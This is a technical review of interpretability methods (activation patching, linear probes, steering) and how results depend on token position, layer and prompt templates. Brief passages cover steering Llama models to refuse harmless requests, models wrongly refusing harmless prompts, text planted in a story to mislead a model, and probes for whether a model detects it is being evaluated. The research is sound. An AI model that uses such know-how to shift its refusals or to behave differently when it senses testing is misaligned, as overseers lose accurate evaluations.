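All the sweeps so far restore a vector in a damaged run, so they test sufficiency. Damaging a vector in an intact run tests necessity, and as in the "Nobel Peace" example, the two tests can disagree. Suppose that two positions, A and B, matter for an answer that scores 1 when both are intact and 0 when both are damaged:

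| How A and B combine | Gain from restoring only A | Loss from damaging only A |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 |
| They add up, A giving 0.6 and B 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Only the additive case gives the same result in both tests. Restoring alone would miss A in the first row, and damaging alone would miss it in the second.

Whether an activation is sufficient also depends on the context that remains in the recipient run. In causal tracing, the vector over "le" can restore "Seattle" only because the words "is in the city of" are intact. The same vector might have no effect in an unrelated sentence.

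Choe and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in the Qwen-based models. Restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, concentrated in the fourth layer. They then restored a vector while holding a chosen layer's attention output in its damaged state. This should have removed most of the benefit if that output were needed, but it removed very little.

They concluded that this test doesn't suppress attention enough, and switched to a stronger one that zeroes the updates at the last subject token over five consecutive layers. That test confirmed a role for early attention. But the same pattern would appear if several layers can bring in the same information, because blocking one would change little, while blocking five would also remove the backups.

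### Sentiment stored at commas and full stops

Punctuation marks are useful for testing whether a model stores information at intermediate positions, because a comma has no sentiment or factual content of its own. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "John feels very". The researchers measured the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous" in Pythia-2.8b.

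Tigges and colleagues replaced the value vectors, which attention heads copy from one position to another, with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed. They kept the attention weights fixed because the model might otherwise have stopped attending to the patched commas. The logit difference fell by 37% when they patched only the two commas after the preferences, by 38% when they patched only the phrases before the commas, and by 75% when they patched both.

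The first two figures add up to the third, as in the last row of the table above. About half of the effect therefore reaches the answer through the commas, and the other half comes from the phrases without passing through the commas. This holds for fixed attention weights, but a model free to change them might compensate for part of the damage.

The punctuation mattered more when the preference was further from the end of the prompt. In a version with full stops, Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each preference and divided the effect of changing the full stops by the effect of changing the phrases:

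| Irrelevant tokens | Effect of full stops / effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

A sweep on short prompts could therefore underestimate how much a model relies on punctuation in longer ones.

They also tested film reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly and that contained at least one comma. Removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much. The same interventions reduced the logit difference by 71% and 18%, so the commas accounted for only about a quarter of that effect. Tigges and colleagues emphasise the "nearly half" figure, but it depends on the metric.

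### Punctuation in a reasoning task

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether the vectors at punctuation marks were necessary or sufficient for a model's answers. Their prompts gave facts and rules and then asked a question, as in "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer true, false or unknown. They tested necessity by setting the vectors at the full stops and the question mark to zero at one layer, and sufficiency by setting all the other vectors to zero instead.

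The punctuation marks were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's. In Gemma, they were sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of those three.

When Chauhan and colleagues tested the question mark and the full stops separately in GPT-2, they found that most of the result came from the question mark. It was both necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers. The full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

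In the example, the question mark is the last token of the prompt. If that is true of the whole dataset, the late-layer result probably reflects the token's final position rather than punctuation. The final position is always sufficient after the last layer, so the new finding is that it already holds enough to answer the question by layer 7. Continuing the prompt after the question mark, for instance with "Answer:", would separate the two explanations.

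Zeroing is also a harsh intervention. At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when Chauhan and colleagues kept only the question mark's activations, but low when they kept those of every token except the full stops. They suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. The mixture of ordinary and zero vectors may also make the model behave unpredictably, much like the noise in causal tracing.

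Swapping vectors between prompts avoids setting activations to zero. Chauhan and colleagues replaced only the vector at the first full stop. For example, they replaced the one after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked "Is Ben purple?" In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the donor sentence was about 20% in most layers but rose to around 60% at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, but the swap made little difference in Gemma. DeepSeek and GPT-2 therefore seem to store some of the sentence's information at its full stop at that layer. The evidence for storage at punctuation is fairly good in Pythia, GPT-2 and this DeepSeek model, but it doesn't extend to every decoder-only transformer.

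### Moving the question without the story

A vector at the final position can also hold an instruction to find something that the model has not yet found. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, showed this with prompts that consist of a context and a request, such as a story followed by a question about it. Suppose the donor asks for the city in a story set in Valencia, and the recipient asks for the name of the main character in a story about Bob in Paris. They replaced the recipient's vector at the final position, one layer at a time. In Pythia-2.8b, the output depended on the layer:

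| Layer of the patch | Output | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Recipient's question, recipient's story | Bob |
| 15–16 | Donor's question, recipient's story | Paris |
| After 27 | Donor's question, donor's story | Valencia |

In the middle layers, the activation at the final position encodes what the question asks for but not yet the answer. If this activation is taken from a prompt that asks for a city and patched into another prompt, the remaining layers retrieve a city from the recipient prompt's story, because that is the only story they can attend to. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching.

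Comparing only "Valencia" with "Bob" would have missed the effect, because the patched model gives neither answer. Variengien and Winsor measured it by scoring all three possible answers, which they could do because they had built their prompts so that every question could be asked of every story in the same task.

The result held in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, meaning that the answer to the donor's request about the recipient's context reached at least 70% of the model's normal probability. The combinations covered 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on question answering, translation, factual recall and other retrieval tasks, and included only those in which the model was accurate without patching. The main exception was a simple pattern-copying task in large models. The models date from 2023 or earlier.

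Request-patching also worked when the question came before the story in the donor prompt and after it in the recipient, which suggests that the vector represents the question's meaning rather than the prompt's layout. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that, in factual recall, the relation reached the final position before information about the subject did.

In one application, Variengien and Winsor planted text in the story to make Pythia-12b name the wrong city, which reduced its accuracy to 15.5%. Patching in the final-position vector from a single clean prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%. They tested only one question, about the city, so it is unclear how well this works for more complicated requests.

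A patch at the final position can have no effect at layer 5, transfer the question at layer 16, and transfer the answer at layer 30, so "the final position" is too imprecise without the layer.

### Lining up prompts of different lengths

All these experiments need a rule for matching donor positions to recipient positions. The simplest is to use only pairs with the same number of tokens. Tigges and colleagues did this for film reviews to make sentiment words more likely to line up, and obtained 460 pairs. But equal length doesn't guarantee that tokens at the same position play the same role. The fourth token may be an emotional adjective in one review and "the" in the other, so patching would put the adjective's activation in the article's place. The restriction also changes the sample by excluding names and phrases that have no partner of the same length.

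Another approach is to match named landmarks, such as the last subject token or the final position. Meng and colleagues averaged their maps by landmark so that names of different lengths could contribute to the same column. Variengien and Winsor needed only one landmark, the final position. Tokens with the same label may play different roles, however. "Electric" and "le" are both last subject tokens, but only "le" completes a name that the model still needs. The label "middle subject tokens" also groups names that have one middle token with names that have five, and a one-token name has no middle token.

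Copying a vector to a different position causes a further problem in GPT-2. The model adds a position vector to each token embedding, so a vector copied from position 12 to position 15 may still encode position 12. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which apply position inside each attention layer rather than adding it to the residual stream. Vectors in these models can still contain position information computed in earlier layers.

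A third option is to interpolate between template markers. If both prompts have a marker before and after the user's message, a script can match positions by how far they are through the message. If the donor's message has 10 tokens and the recipient's has 15, recipient position 6 is 40% of the way through and receives the vector from donor position 4. Every recipient position gets a donor vector, but the method ignores what the tokens are. If both messages begin with the same four-token name, the vector from the last token of the donor's name goes to position 6, two tokens after the recipient's name ends. Filling 15 positions from 10 also means using five of the donor's vectors twice, which can spread a sharp peak over neighbouring positions.

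Interpolation may be enough to locate an effect somewhere in the first half of a message, but not on a particular token. For all three methods, it helps to run a control that patches from a second donor, which has the same answer as the recipient but differs from it in length and wording as much as the first donor does. A correctly aligned patch should then leave the answer nearly unchanged. If the logit difference changes anyway, at least part of the effect in the main experiment probably comes from inserting a vector that doesn't fit its new position.

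## Studies that probe and intervene at the same positions

Most of the probe and patching sweeps described so far come from different studies, with different models and prompts, so their results can disagree for many reasons. A few studies probe and intervene in the same model on the same task. They often find that intervening at the position with the best probe score has little or no effect on the output.

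### Why a good probe can go with a failed patch

Suppose a probe reads a property from position A at layer 20, but patching A at that layer doesn't change the model's answer. There are at least three possible explanations.

- **Passive copying.** Attention has carried the property to A, but no later computation reads it from there.
- **Redundancy.** Later layers do read A, but they also read other positions that carry the same property, and those outweigh the patch.
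- **A finished read.** Other positions took what they needed from A before layer 20, though the property can still be read there.

More patching can help to tell them apart:

| Explanation | Patch A at earlier layers | Patch A and the other carriers together |
|---|---|---|
| Passive copying | No effect | Same effect as patching the others alone |
| Redundancy | Little or no effect | Larger effect than patching the others alone |
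| Finished read | An effect, if A already holds the property | Same effect as patching the others alone |

### A rhyme that can be read at the newline

A model might continue the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," with "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the newline. The model could prepare the rhyme at the newline, or attend to "fright" only when it predicts the rhyme word.

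To find out what the newline contains, Ma and Rui had a Claude model write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families complete them. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyme word each model wrote, and tested them on the other 200. In the largest model of each family, the probe at the newline predicted the rhyme word clearly better than probes at the generated tokens after it, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme and can attend to everything the newline can. On ordinary text, a probe for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

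The newline's largest advantage over the first generated token at any layer rose from 0.11 in Gemma-3-1B to 0.38 in Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, it was indistinguishable from zero.

For the patching experiment, the donor's first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". Ma and Rui counted how many completions rhymed with the donor's word. These are the results when they patched one position at all layers at once:

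| Model | Rhyme word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme information at the newline. With one layer patched at a time, patches at the rhyme word work in the early layers and lose most of their effect around layer 30, just as patches at the newline begin to work. The newline effect peaks at 63% at layer 33. Patching the comma between the two positions has almost no effect at any layer.

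Patching all layers includes the early ones, so the failures in the other models can't be due to later positions having already read the information before the patch. Passive copying seems more likely than redundancy, because in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word still works in late layers, when the newline already has a copy of the old rhyme. The output therefore depends on the word and not on the newline's copy, unless later layers update that copy from the patched word.

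Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions per pair. At layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B, the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, and the 95% interval for the average runs from 48% to 78%. This peak is the highest of 62 layers, so it is probably a little too high. The contrast with the other models holds despite these limitations. Ma and Rui tested steering with far more data and found the same pattern, with success rates of 85% to 95% at Gemma-3-27B's newline in layers 30 to 40.

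It is less clear why Gemma-3-27B differs from the other 13 models Ma and Rui patched. Size alone doesn't explain it, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't show the effect. Gemma-3-27B may not be unique, since Ma and Rui cite a 2025 analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that also found signs of the plan moving to the newline.

### Five heads that carry the rhyme

Since only attention moves information between positions, some heads in Gemma-3-27B must copy the rhyme to the newline. Ma and Rui ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the newline attended to the rhyme word. One head in layer 30 had an attention weight of 0.99, and two in layer 28 had weights of 0.97 and 0.95.

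They then tested the route itself with path patching, which takes two runs:

1. Run the recipient prompt with only the rhyme word's vector replaced by the donor's, and save what the chosen heads write at the newline.
2. Run the recipient prompt unchanged, except that the saved outputs replace what those heads would have written.

Patching the top five heads made 57% of completions take the donor's rhyme. Ma and Rui got 63% by replacing the whole vector at the best layer, so the five heads reproduced about 90% of that effect. Patching random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did replacing MLP outputs at the newline.

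The 90% is only a rough estimate, because both percentages come from the same five pairs of prompts and five heads was the best of several group sizes. The rate was 47% with ten heads and 32% with 15. In a simpler version that took the head outputs from an ordinary donor run, the rate with five heads was 46%. The five heads clearly carry much of the rhyme information, but there is too little data to tell whether they carry three quarters of it or nearly all.

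Replacing the output of a single head had no measurable effect. In the simpler version, even replacing the outputs of three heads together had almost no effect. A researcher who tested heads only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

### One demonstration token against all of them

Redundancy also occurs across positions. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains several worked examples, such as "cat" followed by "CAT", and the model must apply the same rule to a new word. Every example carries information about the task.

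*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) used eight such tasks, including capitalizing a word, repeating it, doubling a number and finding an antonym. Each prompt had five demonstrations. The probe computed the average vector for each task and assigned each new vector to the task with the nearest average. In Llama-3.2-3B, it identified the task with 100% accuracy at the last token of the demonstrations from layer 4 onward. At the first token of the query, its accuracy peaked at 83%, where chance was 12.5%.

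Cheng and Zhang patched by replacing a vector with the average from ten prompts for a different task, and counted a success if the model then performed that task. Patching the last demonstration token never succeeded at any of the 28 layers, and setting its vector to zero at layer 14 didn't reduce accuracy. But when they patched all the demonstration tokens at layer 8, a model that should have repeated words put them in capitals instead in 96% of 50 tests. Patching only the demonstrations' output tokens worked in 94% of tests, and patching only the input tokens never worked.

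Redundancy explains well why patching one token fails. A single demonstration is enough for 64% accuracy, so after a patch to the last demonstration, the other four still specify the recipient's task. The results of patching more positions also fit this explanation. Averaged over three pairs of tasks, replacing ten of about 19 output tokens worked in 10% of tests, while replacing all of them worked in 90%.

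Cheng and Zhang interpret this threshold differently, arguing that every output position contributes necessary information, with little redundancy. That is hard to reconcile with their own finding that adding strong noise to the last demonstration token does not reduce accuracy. It seems more likely that the model follows whichever task most of the tokens indicate. Patching a single demonstration into a prompt whose other demonstrations show no consistent task could test this, because no other task would compete with the patched one.

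The 96% is a best case. Over all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, replacing the output tokens worked in only 16.7% of tests on average, and seven pairs reached 50% or more. The paper's full table for replacing all demonstration tokens averages about 12%, even though Cheng and Zhang say that replacing only the outputs works slightly less well. One of the seven pairs, with capitalisation as the donor task and doubling a number as the recipient task, has a doubtful success rate of 100%. Capitalising a number leaves it unchanged, so a model that just repeated the query may have counted as a success.

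The layer mattered as much as the number of positions:

| Layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success when all demonstration tokens are replaced | 5% | 15% | 96% | 30% | 10% |

The decline after layer 8 seems to occur because attention has by then begun to carry the task to the query, so patching the original span has less effect. The low rate at layer 0 is more surprising, because patching a whole span that early is normally nearly equivalent to replacing its text. The averaging is a likely cause, since the mean of ten different words' representations at layer 0 doesn't correspond to any word.

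Cheng and Zhang also conclude that the query position is necessary, because noise at its first token reduced accuracy by 53% to 100% in layers 0 to 14. But that token appears to be the start of the word the task applies to. If noise destroys "cat", the model can't output "CAT" even if its activations still encode the task.

Cheng and Zhang found that patching a single position failed at the last demonstration token, the separator and the first query token. They didn't test the most promising position, the final one, where Variengien and Winsor transferred a whole request by patching one vector. The title of Cheng and Zhang's paper is therefore too broad.

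All four models in the study have between 1 and 3 billion parameters. For the models other than Llama-3.2-3B, the evidence is ten tests per model on the best pair of tasks, with success rates from 40% to 90%.

### Harmfulness before the template, refusal after it

Probes at two nearby positions can also detect different things because the model represents different information there. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a probe that separates the two groups might be detecting either harmfulness or the model's upcoming refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these using cases where the model mistakenly answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?"

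They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token, which is the final position. At each position and layer, they computed two centres from cases the model had handled correctly: m_1, the average vector for harmful instructions it refused, and m_2, the average for harmless instructions it answered. The grouping score of a new vector h is

s(h) = cos(h, m_1) − cos(h, m_2)

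where cos is the cosine similarity. If a vector has a similarity of 0.71 with the first centre and 0.64 with the second, its score is 0.07, which places it with the refused harmful instructions. A negative score places it with the answered harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues then scored the model's mistakes. These are the groups that they fell into on average:

| Instruction | At the last instruction token | At the last template token |
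|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

At the last instruction token, prompts that the model wrongly refuses or wrongly answers group by whether they are harmful, while at the last template token they group by whether the model is about to refuse. This held for the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, although in Llama-2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers.

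Prompt style could explain part of this. The wrongly refused questions came from a dataset of harmless questions with alarming words, and other questions from that dataset helped define the centre for answered harmless instructions. But both positions were scored on instructions from the same collections, so style alone is unlikely to explain why the grouping reverses between them.

The score also doesn't show that harmfulness is missing from the last template token. Cosine similarity to two averages mostly reflects the largest differences between the groups. A trained probe might still detect harmfulness there along a direction in which the groups differ less.

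### A question that reverses the answer

Zhao and colleagues next computed a steering direction at each of the two positions. The harmfulness direction is the average vector for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the average for refused instructions minus the average for answered ones at the last template token. In Llama-2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

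Low similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions isn't enough to show that they represent different concepts, because a model might store one concept along different directions at different positions. Ordinary steering isn't enough either, because adding either direction to harmless instructions made Llama-3 refuse most of them (94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, each at its best layer).

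They therefore designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After the instruction, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, the correct answer is "No", a word that also often begins a refusal. If a direction makes the instruction seem harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". If it only makes the model more inclined to refuse, the answer should stay "No".

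The harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The two directions also had different effects when both were reversed and tested on harmful instructions. These results are good evidence that the directions do different things, and much stronger evidence than their low cosine similarity.

The study by Zhao and colleagues is weaker evidence about positions, because its steering experiments added each direction to all the instruction tokens, not just the token it came from. The results show that the last instruction token is a good place to find a harmfulness direction, but not that the model uses the harmfulness information at that token. Patching only that token, in a harmful prompt that the model answers or a harmless one that it refuses, would test this more directly. Zhao and colleagues also used small models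 from 2023 and 2024, and they warn that larger ones may differ.

The results fit the distinction Rios-Sialer and colleagues draw between properties of the text and the model's own choice. Zhao and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions vary more across kinds of harm than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, for example, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction.

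### A preference probe that steers one model

Gilg and colleagues steered with their preference probe by adding its weight vector at the tokens of one task in a pair and subtracting it at the tokens of the other. They measured the swing, which is how much more often the model chose a task when steered towards it than when steered away from it.

| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's correlation with preferences, at the layer steered | 0.874 | 0.946 |
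| Swing in choices | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The probe is more accurate on Qwen, but steering along its direction has almost no effect. Making the steering up to 40 times as strong raised the swing to at most 0.17. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Qwen's sparse mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each token passes through only a few of the many MLPs in a layer. They cite other work in which steering had weaker effects on such models. Passive copying could also explain the weak effect. The probe reads the end-of-turn marker, while steering acts on the earlier task tokens. A direction that encodes a preference at the marker does not necessarily influence the choice at those earlier tokens.

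However, the Qwen result comes from a pilot with ten pairs of tasks and six layers. In Gemma, steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26, about 27% to 42% of the way through the network. The pilot tested Qwen at depths of 25%, 50% and beyond, so it would have missed a similar window at the same relative depth. Testing the layers between 25% and 50% would take little compute and would check for such a window before attributing the difference to the architecture.

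In Gemma, the best layers for probing and steering also differ. Steering had its largest effect at layer 23, whereas the probe was most accurate at layer 32 and remained fairly accurate up to layer 59. Choosing the steering layer by probe accuracy would therefore have missed the best one. The model seems to have finished using the preference information at the end-of-turn marker by the late layers. From layer 35 on, patching the marker from a prompt with the two tasks in the opposite order no longer changes the choice, though a probe can still read the preference there.

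Gilg and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's choices depend on the direction. They projected the direction out of the vector at every token, which means subtracting the part of the vector that lies along it. Gemma made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they did this at layer 23. Adding the direction is enough to control the choice, but removing it rarely changes the choice, which suggests that other directions carry the same preference.

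This result is harder to interpret because removing a random direction, their control, changed more choices, with agreement between 75% and 96%. A random direction in a space of 5,376 dimensions should overlap very little with anything the model uses, and steering along one had no effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the random projection disrupts directions the model relies on, but that doesn't explain why it does more damage than removing a direction known to affect choices. They acknowledge that removing a single direction may be too small a change to test necessity, and that removing several would be a better test.

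### Steering where the answer can't be read

Conversely, an intervention can work when a reading method finds nothing. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied this mismatch with function vectors. Each function vector was the average vector at the final position over 15 prompts with correct demonstrations of a task, minus the average over 15 prompts without demonstrations. Adding it at the final position of a new prompt can make the model perform the task without demonstrations.

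For comparison, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding to vectors from earlier layers, and checked whether the correct answer's first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Both methods act at the final position, so the contrast is between layers, not positions.

He tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and counted a method as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering and the logit lens both worked in 58, only steering worked in ten, only the logit lens worked in three, and neither worked in one. In the most striking case, naming the capital of a country with Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy, while the logit lens did not exceed 5.6% at any layer.

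One explanation is that a function vector encodes an instruction, such as "name the capital", rather than the answer. At layer 4, the model still has 28 layers to look up the capital, so the answer may not be there to decode yet. Such an instruction resembles the request that Variengien and Winsor moved between prompts. When Nadaf applied the unembedding to the function vectors themselves, the top tokens were mostly meaningless fragments, even for tasks on which steering was over 90% accurate.

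The strength of the reading method also matters. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations where only steering had worked. When the logit lens decodes nothing, the vector may therefore still contain information about the answer in a form that the last layer doesn't use.

But the comparison favours steering in three ways. The 88% seems to be for the best of eight prompt wordings, since the average over all eight was 66.5%. Nadaf also chose the best layer and strength for steering, but only the best layer for the logit lens. He applied the lens to runs without the function vector, so the model had seen no demonstration of the task.

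The scoring also differed, which may matter a great deal. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the logit lens had to find the answer's first token immediately. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own output calculation, so if a steered model begins its reply with the right capital, the lens must find it there. Yet when Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs of Llama-3.1-8B on this task, it reached only 7.8% at its best layer. Either the model usually wrote something else before the capital, or the scoring used a different token from the one the model produced, such as one without a leading space.

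In instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, by contrast, steering raised the logit lens's accuracy on object colours from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf takes this as a sign that function vectors work differently in Mistral than in Llama and Gemma, but tokeniser differences could produce a similar pattern. Repeating the measurement with the token each steered model actually produced would show how much of the mismatch is due to tokenisation.

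## How a prompt template can make one position look better than it is

A probe can score well at a position even if the property isn't present there, because it can rely on a feature of the prompts' wording or layout that happens to predict the label. Different positions have access to different features, so a flaw in the prompts can raise the score at one position but not the others. A sweep may then pick that position as the best because of how the researcher wrote the prompts.

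*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of the problem. When a researcher compares two conditions to isolate a variable, V, a template confound, C, is a feature of the template that varies with V but isn't part of what V means. The measured difference then reflects both, and no reanalysis of the same data can separate them. The paper studies how models behave, but the definition also fits probing, where V is the property being probed and C is anything else in the prompts that predicts the label.

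### The deciding phrase always comes late

```
The parcel left on Monday and arrived on time.
The parcel left on Monday and arrived too late.
```

Suppose a probe is trained to distinguish on-time deliveries from late ones, using two prompts that are identical up to "arrived". The causal mask makes their activations identical up to that point too, so any probe on those positions has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Probing every position would therefore detect the property only near the end, which could look like evidence that the model gathers the information there. If the prompts opened with "On time:" or "Too late:", a probe could also detect the property at early positions.

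*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) used a template of this kind. Llama-3.2-1B was fine-tuned in stages on questions about people with made-up aliases, and probes were then trained to tell whether an alias came from an early or a late stage. The test prompts were "What does [alias] mean?" followed by "A:" on a new line. The tokens before the alias are the same in every prompt, so probes on those tokens could not tell the stages apart. Accuracy was especially high at the alias's last token and at the final position. These two positions can be compared fairly because the model has processed the whole alias by the time it reaches either one.

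### The answer letter stands in for the property

```
Rome is in Italy. (A) true (B) false. Answer:
Rome is in France. (A) true (B) false. Answer:
```

If "true" is always option A and the model answers correctly, it writes "A" after every true statement and "B" after every false one. The model predicts this letter from the final position, so that position has to encode it. A probe that reads only the letter therefore scores 100%. If the researcher swaps the options, the same probe mislabels every statement and scores 0%. On a test set with half the prompts swapped, it scores 50%.

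The full stop after "Italy" comes before the options, so its vector is the same whichever order the options are in. If a probe there scores 90%, a sweep that uses only one order will rank that position below the final one, even though the probe may read something much closer to truth.

A score far below chance is a warning sign. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC on negated statements was about 0. These probes had learned a feature whose relation to truth reverses when "not" is added, much like the opposite directions that Marks and Tegmark found in early layers. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

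One way to keep the letter out of the label is to probe each option separately. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) takes a vector at each of four options and trains the probe to predict whether that option is correct. As long as the correct answer moves between slots, the probe can't determine the label from the slot alone.

Changing the order of the answer options can also change the model's answers. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) retests 27 questions that a model had answered correctly as written but wrongly after a rewording, putting the options in four different orders. For 12 of them, the model got the original wording wrong in at least one order. The paper also compares a direction computed from each question with a generic direction for the letter of its correct answer. Among questions answered correctly in every order, the question's own direction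 had a small advantage when the rewording added irrelevant text (0.123 on the paper's score) or replaced words (0.103). For changes in grammar, the letter direction did about as well (the difference was −0.038, with an interval that included zero).

### A telltale word next to the probed token

```
Where is the Louvre? Answer honestly:
Where is the Louvre? Answer dishonestly:
```

Here the label is whether the model's reply is honest, and the researcher probes the colon. The word before the colon nearly determines the label, and a single attention layer can copy that word's information to the colon. The probe may therefore detect the instruction rather than the model's intention to lie. The researcher could distinguish the two by testing the probe on replies in which the model disobeys, for example by answering "Paris" when told to be dishonest.

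In the temporal study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the telltale word, such as "development", was the probed token itself.

### One class is longer or has a different layout

```
What is the capital of Peru? (A) Lima (B) Quito (C) Bogotá (D) La Paz
hi, can you help me plan a week in Peru? I like hiking
```

The first prompt looks like a benchmark question and the second like a message from an ordinary user. Researchers often use such prompts to probe for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model represents that someone is testing it. The layout favours late positions because it becomes visible only when the options begin. Length differences also favour late positions, since the tenth token has nine tokens before it in either class, while the last token may have 30 in one class and 15 in the other.

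Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this with probes on the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and user requests, and sampled the requests so that both classes had similar lengths. (Before this, the median was 248 characters for the questions and 113 for the requests.) For a second probe, she added two more groups, test material written as casual dialogue and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24:

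| Prompts | Correct answer | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test material as casual dialogue | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe detects the layout of a benchmark question. When Devbunova rewrote user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

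The second probe's success is less conclusive. It was trained and tested on prompts from the same four groups, and the casual test material all came from one collection of dialogues. A probe could do well by recognising the style of each collection, even if it detected nothing about evaluation. Testing it on a fifth collection, left out of training, would be better.

Another common test set for evaluation awareness has the same weakness. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts alone. It separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, while length alone gave 0.595. Words such as "choices" pointed to evaluation and "write" to deployment. A high score on this set is therefore weak evidence that an activation probe detects anything beyond word choice, although the result doesn't prove that such probes rely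 on the same words.

### The next token is easier to predict in one class

```
The capital of France is
The capital of Burkina Faso is
```

Suppose the label is whether the country is in Europe, and the model predicts the capitals of the European countries in the set more reliably than the others. At the final position, the vector has to encode a prediction of the capital, which may be more confident for Paris than for Ouagadougou. A probe could predict the label from that confidence without relying on any representation of Europe. At the last token of the country's name, the next token is "is" for both France and Burkina Faso, so the model's confidence there is much less useful for predicting the label.

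Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked whether confidence explained their results. For a model trained in two stages, they computed seven statistics of the logits at each position, including the entropy (how spread out the predicted probabilities are) and the largest logit. They divided the range of each statistic into bins and discarded examples until every combination of bins held equal numbers from the two stages. They then trained one probe on the remaining data and another on a random sample of the same size. The second probe shows how much accuracy is lost from having less data, so any further loss in the first means the statistics were helping.

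Balancing made a clear difference at only two of the last ten positions. A separate experiment that balanced six statistics of the activation vectors, such as their length, mainly affected the same two positions, but less strongly. The signal for training order therefore isn't simply a measure of confidence. At one position, the vectors from the two stages had the same average length, but a probe still reached about 70% accuracy.

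The uneven effect matters more than the overall result when choosing a position, because a confound that helps at only two of ten positions can change their ranking even if the signal is real at all ten. The balancing also covered only summary statistics, so a probe could still use differences in which words the model predicts, even between prompts with the same entropy.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also generated 20 continuations from each position and balanced the data on how uncertain and varied the continuations were. This reduced accuracy by up to several percentage points at most positions, so the effect beyond the next token was weaker but more widespread.

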